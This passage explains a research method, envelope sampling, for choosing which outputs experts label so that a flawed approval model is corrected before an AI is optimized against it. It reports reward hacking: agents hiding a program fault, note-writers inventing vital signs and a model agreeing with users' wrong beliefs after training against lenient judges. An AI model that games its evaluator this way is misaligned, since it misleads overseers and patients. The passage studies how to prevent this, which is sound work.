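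In the repair example at β = 0.0635, labels drawn from B have a coverage factor of at least 178, because the agent trained on the current approval model hides the fault 178 times as often as B. The envelope's factor can't exceed 3, since there are only three actions. Fifty labels from the envelope would have at least a 95% chance of including a patch, compared with 5% for fifty labels from B.

In practice, the researchers train an agent on the current approval model, draw outputs from it, and keep the rarer ones more often. The method therefore requires an extra training run as well as the experts' time. It assumes that both the true approval and the corrected approval model are close to the current one, which typically can't be verified, as Dandapanthula and colleagues admit.

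In their first experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The approval model, another language model, scored the notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers labelled eight notes, used the labels to rewrite the scoring instructions, and trained the note-writing model against the revised scores.

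| Note-writer | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage, but the notes ended up barely better than before training. A stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled the notes and judged the results in place of physicians, so the experiment doesn't test errors that the stronger model shares with the weaker one.

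A second experiment used 58 trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong belief. The language model could give either the right answer or the user's, and it agreed with the user 3.1% of the time. Optimizing against a judge that favoured agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on typical answers, it was still above 33%, but 256 labels from the envelope brought it down to 2.1%. The researchers calculated the optimized probabilities exactly instead of training the model, and each label corrected the judge's score for that one answer. The result therefore shows how much choosing labels well helps under ideal conditions.

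Envelope sampling can help even when B is wrong. If B makes the patch too likely, the trial agent produces more patches for the experts to see. Once the approval model rates the patch at −10, even an unanchored assistant chooses the excellent repair. But this works only if the experts can recognize a hidden fault. For the programmer's assistant, the experts might have to wait to see whether the program fails again, which could take months for each label.
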